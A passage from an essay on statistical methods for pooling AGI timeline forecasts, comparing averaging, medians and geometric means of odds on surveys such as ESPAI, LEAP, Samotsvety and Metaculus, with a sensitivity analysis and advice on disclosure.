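If each forecaster's range is about as wide as it should be, averaging their probabilities makes the pooled range too wide, as *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows mathematically. If the forecasters are overconfident, their ranges are too narrow, and the extra width can help correct that.

Tests on past forecasts give mixed results for averaging quantiles. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, leans towards the method, partly because of results from surveys of economists. The method did much worse with expert judgments in other fields. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) examined 49 expert studies. A test at the 5% level would reject the averaged quantiles as statistically inaccurate in 28 of them, whereas accurate quantiles would normally be rejected in only two or three.

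Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, describe similar conflicts between studies of electricity prices over which rule to use. They conclude that the choice should depend on the data, and propose averaging along a line between horizontal and vertical, at whatever angle would have worked best on past forecasts. Nobody can choose an angle that way for AGI, because there are no past arrivals to score forecasts against.

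Averaging probabilities is also more practical for AGI timelines, because some forecasters can't give a year for every percentile. A forecaster who gives AGI an 85% chance of ever arriving has no 90% year, but still has a probability for 2100 or any other date. Averaging probabilities also keeps enormous answers from dominating the results of large surveys. Grace and colleagues found that their results didn't depend on the exact number of years they entered for "never". If they had averaged years, the results would have depended mainly on that number.

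### The median

One can pool the distributions by taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) shows that, under certain conditions, taking the median year for each probability gives the same curve. Adamczewski chose the median for this reason, and in 2024 suspected that the equivalence was a theorem and asked readers for a proof.

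With an odd number of forecasters and curves that always rise, the median of the probabilities and the median of the dates must agree. The median probability for 2040 is at least 50% if most of the curves have reached 50% by then, which is also the condition for the median 50% date to be 2040 or earlier. With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually defined as the average of the middle two values, and the two medians can differ. For two forecasters, they are the two averages in the table above.

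A median is hard to distort because moving an extreme answer further out doesn't change it. According to the 2013 paper, it is also better calibrated than the average of probabilities when forecasters are independent and individually well calibrated. AGI forecasters probably aren't independent, so that result may not apply to them.

The median can be unstable when opinion splits into two camps. Suppose 51 members of a panel give AGI a 5% chance by 2080 and the other 50 give it 95%. The median is 5%, but if one person switches from 5% to 95%, it jumps to 95%. The average stays close to 50% in both cases. Adamczewski found a split like this in ESPAI. The probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, taken from respondents' fitted curves, form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

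### The geometric mean of odds

This rule averages on a different scale. Each probability becomes odds, *O* = *F* / (1 − *F*), and the pooled odds for a year are

*O*(*t*) = *O*₁(*t*)^*w*₁ × *O*₂(*t*)^*w*₂ × … × *O*ₙ(*t*)^*w*ₙ

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds converts them back into a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so the rule is also called averaging log odds.

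Adamczewski compares the geometric mean of odds with a plain average, using two pairs of forecasts. For 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. Replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers the average only slightly, to 5.05%, but lowers the geometric mean's result to 1.0%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this sensitivity as a strength, since someone who gives a very low probability may have a good reason for it.

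Geometric pooling also fits better with Bayesian updating. Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 50%, and a new result doubles both forecasters' odds. Under the geometric rule the pooled odds double too, so it doesn't matter whether one pools before or after the update. With the plain average, updating first gives 42%, while averaging first and then doubling the odds gives 46%. *Support for Geometric Pooling* describes a related problem for the plain average. Suppose forecasters share a prior and update on their own evidence. If an observer treats their probabilities as evidence and applies Bayes' rule, the answer won't match any weighted average of those probabilities, except in trivial cases.

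The main objections come from the blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Applied to timelines, its example has three forecasters who each divide their probability among three periods.

| Forecaster | Before 2035 | 2035 to 2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The geometric mean of odds gives each period 32.5%, so the three add up to only 97.5%. Pooling the cumulative curves avoids this shortfall. It gives a 32.5% chance by 2035 and 67.5% by 2060, which leaves 35% for the middle period instead of 32.5%. The plain average gives each period a third, whether it is applied to the periods or to the cumulative curves.

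The post's other objection, which matters more for AGI, is that one unreliable forecaster can move an average of log odds as far as they like, because log odds have no upper or lower limit. Whether that is worse than giving too little weight to a well-informed forecaster depends on who is in the pool. A commenter under the post simulated forecasters who see different amounts of the same evidence, and averaging log odds did better in that simulation because the best-informed forecasts tended to be the most extreme. The commenter also said that averaged log odds and medians had both consistently beaten averaged probabilities on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions.

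Neither rule is right when forecasters have independent evidence. If two people start at 50% and each drops to 25% after seeing a different, independent piece of evidence, someone who had seen both pieces should drop to 10%. Any average of their two forecasts is still 25%. This error is probably small for AGI forecasts, since most forecasters have seen much the same evidence.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

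Odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by, so a single forecaster who gives 0% for some year sets the geometric pool to 0% for that year. A single 100% likewise sets it to 100%, and the pool is undefined if both occur for the same year. With the two invented forecasters above, the pooled curve would be at 0% until 2040, because the second gives no chance before then, and at 100% afterwards, because the first is certain by then. The pool would put all the probability on 2040 only because the two ranges meet there.

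Adamczewski couldn't apply the rule to ESPAI for this reason. For nearly every year, many respondents' fitted curves were so close to 0 or 1 that the pooled probability went to 0 or 1 as well. Rounding made the problem worse, because computers can store a billionth of a billionth but round one minus that number to exactly 1. More precise arithmetic could fix the rounding, but not the answers of the many respondents who had entered 0% or 100% themselves.

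The standard way to handle extreme answers is winsorizing, which replaces them with a less extreme limit. The choice of limit has a large effect on the pooled result.

| Value used instead of 0% | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| One in a million | 20% |
| 0% left as it is | 0% |

The plain average of the original answers is 45%, the same as the geometric pool with a 10% limit. Adamczewski found a similar match in the real data. For both HLMI and FAOL, averaging probabilities gave about the same curve as the geometric rule with odds limited to around 1 to 10. He considers that limit extreme, because the survey asked people for their 10% and 90% dates. So the plain average discards much of what respondents said about the tails. The alternative is to decide how far to believe someone who typed 0%, and the survey data don't show how to do that.

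### Samotsvety's eight forecasts

Samotsvety published the answers of all eight forecasters who took part in January 2023, so anyone can apply each pooling rule to them. The team's numbering of the forecasters skips 2.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 | N/A |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 | 2088 |
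| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 | N/A |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 2250 |

For a given year, the choice of pooling rule makes almost no difference. The pooled chance of advanced AI by 2050 is 63% as a plain average, 65% as a median and 63% as a geometric mean of odds. For 2100, the results are 81%, 80% and 82%. No individual forecast for these years is close enough to 0% or 100% to make the results differ much.

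The pooled dates differ more.

| Method | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety's average of the years given | 2041 | 2164, from six forecasters |
| Median, counting "N/A" as later than any year | 2038 | 2225 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 2043 | 2104 |

F8 and F9 account for the three-year gap between the average, 2041, and the median, 2038. Without them, the average would be 2037. The median would be the same whether F9's date was 2060 or 2160.

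Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to each forecaster's answers and pooled the curves with the geometric mean of odds, which gave a 50% date of 2043. Joining each forecaster's answers with straight lines instead gives a 50% date between 2040 and 2041, whether the results are pooled with the geometric mean of odds or by averaging the probabilities. The gamma curves therefore account for the difference between those dates and 2043.

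At 90%, the methods include different people. The average of 2164 leaves out F1 and F6, who gave no date. The median counts them as later than everyone else, so the middle two of the eight answers are 2200 and 2250, and the median is 2225. That figure isn't very reliable either, because it is the midpoint of a 50-year gap between two round answers.

Epoch's 2104 is much earlier because its pooled curve is already at 89% in 2100, one point short of 90%. The same pooling rule gives 82% for 2100 when applied to the forecasters' actual answers. The extra seven points come from fitted curves that rise faster than those answers. F1, for example, gave a 50% chance by 2034, 75% by 2050 and only 78% by 2100, but a gamma curve through the first two points would be well over 90% by 2100. F7 expected the climb from 80% to 90% to take 150 years. For anyone quoting Samotsvety on the distant future, "about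 81% by 2100" is safer than any of the three 90% dates, because all eight forecasters gave a probability for 2100 and the figure doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

The choice of rule also matters little for more recent forecasts of mostly cognitive work. One example gives equal weight to LEAP's experts, without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, and to Scott Alexander, who published more percentiles than Kokotajlo and can represent Kokotajlo too. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% date between 2043 and 2044, while averaging their medians, 2057 and 2034, gives one between 2045 and 2046. The geometric mean of odds gives exactly the same 50% date as averaging probabilities, as it always does for two equally weighted forecasters.

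### Adamczewski's single date for ESPAI

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey produced a much later median date than the one usually quoted. He merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL, gave the two sets equal weight, fitted curves that pass through every answer, and pooled them with the median. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches those probabilities in 2031, 2047 and 2110.

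Most of the 26-year difference at 50% comes from merging the two questions, not from the new pooling rule. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps the questions separate, his methods give 50% dates very similar to the published ones. He also found that the fitted curves have little effect.

His table lets us estimate what merging would do without the median. The third row here averages the published HLMI and FAOL curves, with straight lines between the known points.

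| Answers and pooling rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, average of probabilities (estimated) | About 2036 | About 2080 | Between 2110 and 2843 |
| Both, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL row is Adamczewski's reconstruction, which is why it has 2110 where Grace and colleagues have 2116.)

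Merging alone moves the 50% date about three decades later, or slightly less because the real curves rise faster at first than straight lines do. Switching to the median then moves it a few years earlier. The median has a bigger effect at the ends, moving the 20% date about 12 years later and the 80% date at least seven years earlier. Adamczewski's 80% date is earlier than the one for either question alone, which no average of the two curves could produce.

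Adamczewski found this narrowing for every question he plotted. In early years, most respondents give low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which raises the average above the median. In late years, most are nearly certain, and a doubtful minority pulls the average below the median. The median curve is narrower than the average curve because taking the median sets aside a minority at each end. He says his confidence that the median is an improvement is "very low".

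He is moderately confident about merging the HLMI and FAOL answers. The two are close enough in meaning that he treats them as two wordings of one question, and AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a lot. He also argues that one number is going to circulate anyway, and he would prefer it to reflect both questions. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey's preprint, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six of them only for HLMI and one for both.

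Grace and colleagues also have good reasons for presenting the questions separately. They consider the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable, and the two sets of questions came with different instructions and lead-ins. Respondents may have understood the questions differently too, for instance by thinking of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. If so, the merged date of 2073 mixes answers to two different questions and isn't a forecast of either event.

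The merged date also depends on how much weight each question gets. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to make the shares equal. Weighting by the number of respondents would move the estimate from 2080 to about 2067. Neither weighting is obviously right, since the survey's designers decided how many people saw each question.

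The citation count is a strong argument against reporting HLMI alone, but a weaker one for merging, because reporting the two dates side by side would also solve the problem. Adamczewski would rather people quoted a range, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, than the 50% date. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds, but the 2024 results still gave two separate dates.

### Epoch AI's two pools

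Epoch's 2023 review of timelines is mostly of historical interest now, since its newest input was Samotsvety's forecast from January 2023. It is still one of the few attempts to pool many kinds of forecast with explicit weights, and it used different rules for models and for people's judgments. Eight staff members each chose a set of weights, and Epoch averaged them.

| Forecast | Weight | Chance by 2050 | 50% date |
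|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Biological anchors | 50% | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 16% | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insights-based model | 3% | 8% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 25% | 2064 |
| Models pooled | | 27% | 2089 |
| **Judgments** | | | |
| Samotsvety | 40% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 23% | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 17% | 60% | 2040 |
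| Holden Karnofsky | 12% | 44% | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 8% | 40% | 2059 |
| Judgments pooled | | 57% | 2045 |

Most of the models that predict late arrival dates don't use the details of current AI. For example, semi-informative priors start from how long researchers have tried to build advanced AI without succeeding, and the phase transitions model starts from the history of jumps in economic growth.

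Epoch averaged the models' probabilities because each model rests on its own assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is right, and the weights are the chances that each is the right one, then

P(AI by *t*) = P(model 1 is right) × P(AI by *t*, if model 1 is right) + … + P(model *n* is right) × P(AI by *t*, if model *n* is right)

This is the weighted average of probabilities, so the rule follows from the interpretation, but the interpretation is only approximate. The brain emulation model estimates when a whole human brain will be simulated, and AI could easily arrive without that. All five models could also be wrong.

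Epoch combined the judgments with the geometric mean of odds because it considered each one to be someone's overall view, which already took the various models and arguments into account.

The 44-year gap between the two pools comes almost entirely from their inputs rather than from the use of two pooling rules. Both rules give 57% for 2050 when applied to the judgments' published probabilities. For the models, the geometric rule gives 24% by 2050 and the plain average gives 29%, and both give 51% by 2100. (Epoch's own figures, 27% and 54%, differ a little because it pooled fitted curves.) The choice of rule matters more for later dates, where the models disagree by centuries. The pooled models don't reach 90% until 3022, and Epoch warned that this pool was especially sensitive to the method.

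The average of the model-based forecasts was also sensitive to the weights. The staff gave biological anchors between 14% and 83% of the weight. The average chance by 2050 is 16% with the weights of the person who trusted it least, and 41% with those of the person who trusted it most. For the judgment-based forecasts, all eight sets of weights give between 54% and 59%. Careful weighting therefore matters mainly when the sources disagree.

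Epoch sensibly didn't combine 2089 and 2045 into one date. It described the models as roughly a starting point and the judgments as what people believed after considering more evidence. Averaging the two pools would also have counted the biological anchors model at least twice, since Cotra's judgment draws on it.

### What a pool of different events describes

Epoch also cautioned that its sources defined the event in slightly different ways. The same caution applies to almost any pool of published AGI forecasts, and to Adamczewski's merged curve if HLMI and FAOL are different events.

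An average of probabilities still has a meaning in that case, though perhaps not a useful one. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the survey gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2110 and FAOL a 50% chance, which average 65%. This is the chance of being right for someone who tosses a coin to pick one of the two events and bets that it will happen by 2110. It differs from the chance that both will happen by then, which is at most 50%, and from the chance that at least one will, which is at least 80%.

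The coin can represent a reader's uncertainty about which of several definitions of "AGI" will turn out to matter. If the reader weights each forecast by the chance that its definition is the relevant one, the average is their probability that AGI in the relevant sense has arrived. Epoch used the same argument for its models. But these weights have to reflect the relevance of each definition and not the forecaster's track record, so even a superforecaster's answer should get no weight if it is about an irrelevant event.

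Medians and geometric means of odds have no such interpretation. If three forecasters each forecast a different event, the median for 2040 might be the chance of one event and the median for 2060 the chance of another. Anyone who must pool across definitions should therefore average probabilities, and use the other rules only for forecasts of a single event. Where the events have a logical order, pooling separately for each one is more informative, because the gap between the curves shows how much depends on the definition.

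## Testing how far the choices move the result, and reporting it

Nearly every step so far involved a choice that another careful person could have made differently. Repeating the calculation with different choices shows which ones matter, and a small set of forecasts is enough for this test.

### Nine recent forecasts

The dataset below uses the newest forecast from each source. Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the author, so 2028 is a reasonable median for the AI Futures Project. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The Metaculus median for general AI had moved to November 2030 by mid-2026.

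*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives a median of 2030 for the AI Digest survey's round about 2025. Another round closed in January 2026, and a repeat of this exercise should use its median instead. The last entry is a median of 2040 for full automation, which the researcher Ege Erdil gave in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026.

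| Forecast | Asked | Event, with any condition | Physical work? | Year at 50% | Other published points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI, if nobody deliberately slows development | No | 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | General AI | Yes | 2030 | 25% by March 2028, 75% by October 2036 |
| AI Digest survey | Winter 2024–25 | AI beats humans at every cognitive task | No | 2030 | |
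| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge work jobs | No | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Probably | 2040 | About 20% before 2029, for AI that beats any human expert |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI, if science continues undisrupted | Yes | 2042 | |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, if before 2100 | No | 2047 | 80% before 2100 |
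| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | No | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065, 80% before 2100 |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | FAOL | Yes | 2098 | |

A 50% date is the only figure that all nine forecasts give, so the simplest pooled result is the median of those dates, 2040. Because the number of forecasts is odd, a median of the full curves would also reach 50% in 2040. The average of the nine dates is 2044.

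### Changing one choice at a time

Each row of this table starts again from all nine forecasts and makes a single change.

| Change | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2044 |
| Drop events that include physical work | 2034 | 2038 |
| Drop forecasts more than a year old | 2037 | 2038 |
| Remove LEAP's condition | 2040 | 2046 |
| Count each organisation once | 2034 | 2040 |
| Drop FAOL only | 2037 | 2038 |
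| Add Samotsvety's 2038 | 2039 | 2044 |

Removing the condition moves LEAP's experts from 2050 to about 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't publish the superforecasters' quartiles, so the table adds an assumed seven years to their date too. The median doesn't move, because both LEAP dates were already later than 2040. In August 2026 a commenter on the AI Futures Project's update put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI less than two and a half years away. Using that instead of the November forecast would change the earliest date in the list by a year or so, but not the median.

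The row on organisations replaces each organisation's pair of dates with their average, which is 2070 for ESPAI and 2048 or 2049 for LEAP. That leaves seven forecasts, and Alexander's is the median. But grouping sources by organisation is crude. The AI Futures Project helped to create the AI Digest survey, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) describes the survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". Alexander also mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. Merging these three into one source, while still averaging the ESPAI and LEAP pairs, returns the median to 2040.

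The rule of dropping forecasts that include physical work is hard to apply, and one doubtful entry can cancel its whole effect on the median. The table leaves out Erdil's forecast because full automation presumably includes plumbing and surgery. If Erdil meant cognitive work only, the median is 2037 instead of 2034. The AI Digest survey is also hard to classify, because its definition closely follows ESPAI's, but the AI Futures Project's summary limits it to cognitive tasks. If its respondents had physical tasks in mind, dropping it along with Erdil's forecast and the other excluded forecasts leaves a median between 2040 and 2041.

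Which individuals are included matters as much. In a November post, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. He would also be surprised not to see something close to this by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. That implies a median in 2028, though for a somewhat different event. Adding it as a tenth forecast moves the pooled median from 2040 to 2037.

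The choice of ESPAI question format affects the pooled median less than the 17-year gap between the two formats suggests. If the formats differed in the same proportion in 2024 as in 2023, the HLMI forecast would be about 2037 in one and 2050 in the other. The pooled median would be 2037 using the earlier date and 2040 using the later one.

### Changing several choices together

The effects of these choices can't simply be added together. Dropping forecasts that include physical work moves the median six years earlier, and dropping old forecasts moves it three years earlier, but dropping both groups moves it slightly later, to between 2040 and 2041. That leaves only four forecasts, two of them from LEAP.

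Five choices with two options each give 32 combinations. The choices are whether to keep physical work, keep old forecasts, remove LEAP's condition and count each organisation once, and whether to use the median or the average. The results range from 2032 to 2046.

The earliest combined date comes from dropping physical work, keeping old forecasts, counting each organisation once and taking the median. The latest comes from keeping every forecast as a separate entry, removing LEAP's condition and taking the mean. Both sets of choices can be defended in good faith, so someone who had decided on an answer beforehand could find a respectable method for most years between the two dates.

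Fourteen years is much less than the 70 years between the earliest and latest forecasts in the dataset, so pooling does narrow the range. However, half of the 16 results that use a median are exactly 2034, which is Scott Alexander's date, and the baseline of 2040 is Ege Erdil's. In a set this small, the pooled median is always one source's answer or the midpoint between two, and which sources those are depends on the choices made in pooling. The median can look stable just because the same person's forecast stays in the middle.

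The range also covers only the choices made by the person combining the forecasts, and all nine sources could share an error. Todd found that over 18 months most groups expected slower progress than occurred, though his rule of thumb is that things AI company leaders predicted within six months took six to 18. If the wait to 2040 were a quarter too long because the sources underestimated progress, the date would be 2037. That correction would be a guess, because short-range errors may not carry over simply to long-range dates. By Todd's account, superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did, yet LEAP's superforecasters give the earlier date for AGI.

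### Why a regression can't separate the effects

A tempting alternative is to collect more forecasts and let a regression estimate how many years each trait adds. For forecast *i*, a simple version would be

*T*ᵢ = *a* + *b* × Physicalᵢ + *c* × Conditionalᵢ + *g* × LEAPᵢ + *e*ᵢ

where *T* is the 50% date, each trait is 1 if the forecast has it and 0 if it doesn't, and *e* is whatever the traits leave unexplained. Here "conditional" means assuming arrival before 2100.

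In this dataset, all the LEAP forecasts have that condition and none of the others do. The two columns are therefore identical, and the data can determine only the sum *c* + *g*. Ignoring physical work, LEAP's dates average about five years later than the other seven, and *c* = 5 and *g* = 0 would fit that gap as well as *c* = −7 and *g* = 12.

Assuming arrival before 2100 makes forecasts earlier, because it removes only late dates and "never". Calculated from LEAP's own percentiles, the assumption moves the experts' median about seven years earlier. A regression without the LEAP column would instead show it making forecasts five years later, because the estimate would include a difference that comes from the people LEAP asked or from its definition.

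Forecasts that include physical work average almost 15 years later than those that don't, but this apparent effect comes entirely from one question in one survey, on the full automation of labor (FAOL). Without FAOL, forecasts that include physical work average half a year earlier than the others, even though it seems reasonable to expect later dates given how hard robotics is.

Collecting 50 forecasts instead of nine wouldn't necessarily help. If 20 of them came from ESPAI, they would all share its definitions and invitation list, and each would have one of its four survey dates. Because traits vary together from source to source, the effective number of observations is closer to the number of sources than to the number of forecasts. A regression with half a dozen traits and about that many sources can fit almost any data.

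Separating the effects requires varying something within a source while keeping the rest fixed. Grace and colleagues did this by assigning question formats at random. But randomisation isolates a single cause only if the versions differ in a single way. The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways, so the gap between them measures the combined effect of those differences.

Asking the same people the same question twice isolates change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its question about AI's impact by 2040. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely description rose from 38% to 53% in nine months.

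A third design is to ask several groups identical questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public how AI would affect the US economy. Differences between those groups can't come from the wording, but we can't tell from the comparison why the groups differ, because people weren't randomly assigned to them.

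### Which conclusions survive

A conclusion is worth repeating if it holds under every reasonable set of choices. "AGI is more likely than not by 2035" doesn't hold under all of them, because the combined date is 2035 or earlier in only 11 of the 32 combinations, and ten of those 11 use the median.

We can test the claim more directly by estimating each source's probability that advanced AI will arrive by the start of 2035. Most of these estimates require interpolating in a straight line between published points, and a few require borrowing figures from elsewhere.

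| Forecast | Chance by 2035 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 80% | Brendan Halstead's August figure for the Automated Coder |
| Metaculus users | 67% | Line from November 2030 to October 2036 |
| AI Digest survey | 67% | Borrowed from Metaculus, which has a similar median |
| Scott Alexander | 52% | Line from 2034 to 2045 |
| Ege Erdil | 36% | Line from 20% before 2029 to 50% by 2040 |
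| ESPAI, HLMI | 30% | Line from zero in December 2024 to 50% in 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 16% | The experts' curve, shortened to fit a 2047 median |
| LEAP experts | 14% | Line from zero in 2026 to 25% in 2039, times 80% |
| ESPAI, FAOL | 10% | The 2023 round reached 10% in 2037 |

Halstead's figure is a judgment. According to the AI Futures Project, the model's probability of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2035 was nearly 90%, and Halstead lowered this to 80% because it felt too confident. TED-AI is a harder milestone, but the group's November forecasts were for earlier dates, so 80% may be about right.

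The plain average of the nine forecasts is 41%. Three changes could be made: dropping forecasts that include physical work, dropping old forecasts, and counting each organisation once. Applying all, some or none of them gives eight averages between 40% and 54%, only one of which is above 50%. The AI Futures figure is conditional on nobody slowing development. If there were a one-in-three chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival by 2035, that figure would fall to 53% and the average would fall by three points.

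The sources support a probability of roughly 40% to 50% by 2035, and this range holds under nearly all the choices. They don't support calling arrival by then either "more likely than not" or "unlikely". The range is also steadier than the date at which the probability reaches 50%, because the pooled curve rises slowly in the 2030s and a small change in probability moves that date by several years.

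The same method gives a minimum for 2050 without any curve fitting, because each source's chance by 2050 is at least the last figure it gave for an earlier year. The average is 52%, using 80% for the AI Futures Project, 75% for Metaculus and Alexander, 50% for the AI Digest survey, Erdil and HLMI, 40% for each LEAP group and 10% for FAOL. Every other combination gives a higher minimum, so the conclusion "more likely than not by 2050" still stands. If the AI Futures Project's 80% is too high and 50% is used instead, the minimum falls to 49%, just under half. The true average should be well above the minimum, since several of the figures are for the 2030s.

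The claim "more likely than not this century" also passes, but until recently it would have failed under one definition, FAOL, whose 50% date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and is now 2098.

#### "Earlier than five years ago"

This claim is best supported when each source is compared with its own earlier forecasts. Both ESPAI dates, the Metaculus date for general AI and Lifland's median have moved earlier by about ten years or more since 2021 or 2022, while Kokotajlo's has moved very little. No source with a record that long has a later date now than it did then.

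LEAP started in 2025, so its data can't confirm the claim. The closest comparison is with the superforecasters in the 2022 XPT, whose median was 2060. The median for LEAP's superforecasters was 2047, or about 2054 without the condition. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so the comparison adds only a little evidence.

#### "Experts agree"

Two groups can have nearly the same median even when their members disagree widely. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave AGI a median 80% chance before 2100, and their dates are three years apart. But disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues studied. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the middle half of the ESPAI researchers gave full automation by 2048 chances from 1% to 60%.

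Two people can keep disagreeing even when they share a model and an employer. The commenter on the August update also noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI hadn't drawn closer as the dates approached, and that the ratio between the times left until each median had been growing. Lifland replied that a ratio is a poor measure, because medians one day and ten days away would have much the same practical implications, but agreed that the persistent gap was "somewhat concerning".

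Most LEAP experts seem to think a panel like theirs will probably recognise AGI this century. Because that covers a period of 74 years, their agreement shouldn't be treated as support for any particular decade.

### Is the direction more reliable than the dates?

In the RAND report, Sarma and colleagues similarly describe the movement towards earlier dates as a robust signal, but the dates themselves as highly sensitive to definitions and methods. As evidence of the movement, they note that dates from surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all become earlier. They also cite the HLMI and FAOL dates, which both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the Metaculus dates for both its weaker and stronger questions, which fell from about 50 years away to about five.

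They are clearly right about the dates. Their claim about direction holds since 2022 but is weaker over other periods. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI barely moved, and the date for FAOL moved 28 years later. The Metaculus forecast for general AI changed direction twice in under two years.

| Date of the Metaculus forecast | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
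| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The first row comes from a copy of the Metaculus question with 1,499 forecasters. The second comes from the page of a different Metaculus question, by Anthony (2020), which lists the general AI forecast as related. The median moved two and a half years earlier when measured from October 2025, but seven months later when measured from early 2025. RAND's "five years" fits the early 2025 median, but by that autumn the median for the stronger question was nearly eight years away.

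The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they call the methods independent. HLMI and FAOL come from the same survey, sent to the same invitation list. Metaculus users, survey respondents and modellers all watched the same model releases, so they were bound to be surprised at about the same time.

The AI Futures Project is a small example of the same problem. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to three ways of extrapolating to the Automated Coder, from coding speed-ups, company revenue and METR's time horizons, yet was struck in August that they gave nearly the same date "independently". The group admitted that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although it had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs.

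Even so, forecasters moved to earlier dates after 2022 under almost any definition. People often treat this shift as a prediction of the next revision, but it only describes past opinion. FutureSearch points out that a good Bayesian shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecast will move. Someone who expects to give an earlier date next year already has a reason to give it today. Once they have done so, their next revision could go either way, however many times they have moved their date earlier before.

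Whether "timelines keep getting shorter" is true depends on the month you start from, so a careful version of RAND's claim would name the period, as in "forecasts of most kinds moved earlier between 2022 and 2026".

### What a published aggregate should disclose

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) sets an old median "expert estimate" of 2060 to 2070 beside a Metaculus median of 2033 and says the number has "collapsed", without disclosing that the two come from different people answering different questions. The largest survey of experts gave 2061 in 2016 and 2047 in 2023, a shift about half as large. The article also gives the 2023 HLMI date as 2040 instead of 2047 and misdates Samotsvety's January 2023 forecasts to January 2026.

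Metaculus had a much later median in 2020, about 50 years away according to the article, so the forecast timeline did shorten. A table with one row per source would have shown this accurately, and would probably have exposed the other errors before publication.

For each source, that table needs:

- the event in the source's own words, with any condition
- the dates on which people answered
- who answered, how many there were, and how they were recruited
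- the question format
- every percentile the source published, with extrapolated ones marked

A report should print the exact wording of a question close to its result. Bouchard points out that LEAP's first report presented results as probabilities on page 38, while the question, on page 104, asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario. The mismatch would have been easy to see if the question had been beside the results.

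Whoever pools the forecasts should also report which sources they left out, which pooling rule and weights they used, and what the result would be under the alternatives they considered. Sarma and colleagues call for transparent sensitivity analysis of influential AI models, and the same standard should apply to an average of forecasts. Ideally, the person pooling makes these choices before calculating the result. If they try 32 combinations, readers learn very little unless they publish all 32 results.

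Adamczewski's advice to give two points on the curve instead of the 50% date is sound for the headline. In a footnote, he adds that his 20% and 80% dates for ESPAI, 2048 and 2103, can be rounded to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything of value. Giving two dates keeps readers from mistaking a median for a due date and shows them that the forecast is a wide distribution, which a single year hides no matter how many caveats follow it.

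They don't show how much the curve itself depends on the method. A reader given only 2103 couldn't tell that the 80% date is 2110 for HLMI alone and 2843 for FAOL alone. Each point on the curve needs its own range across the main choices. His longer suggested description also includes the spread of opinion among experts.

Following that advice, someone could summarise the nine forecasts like this:

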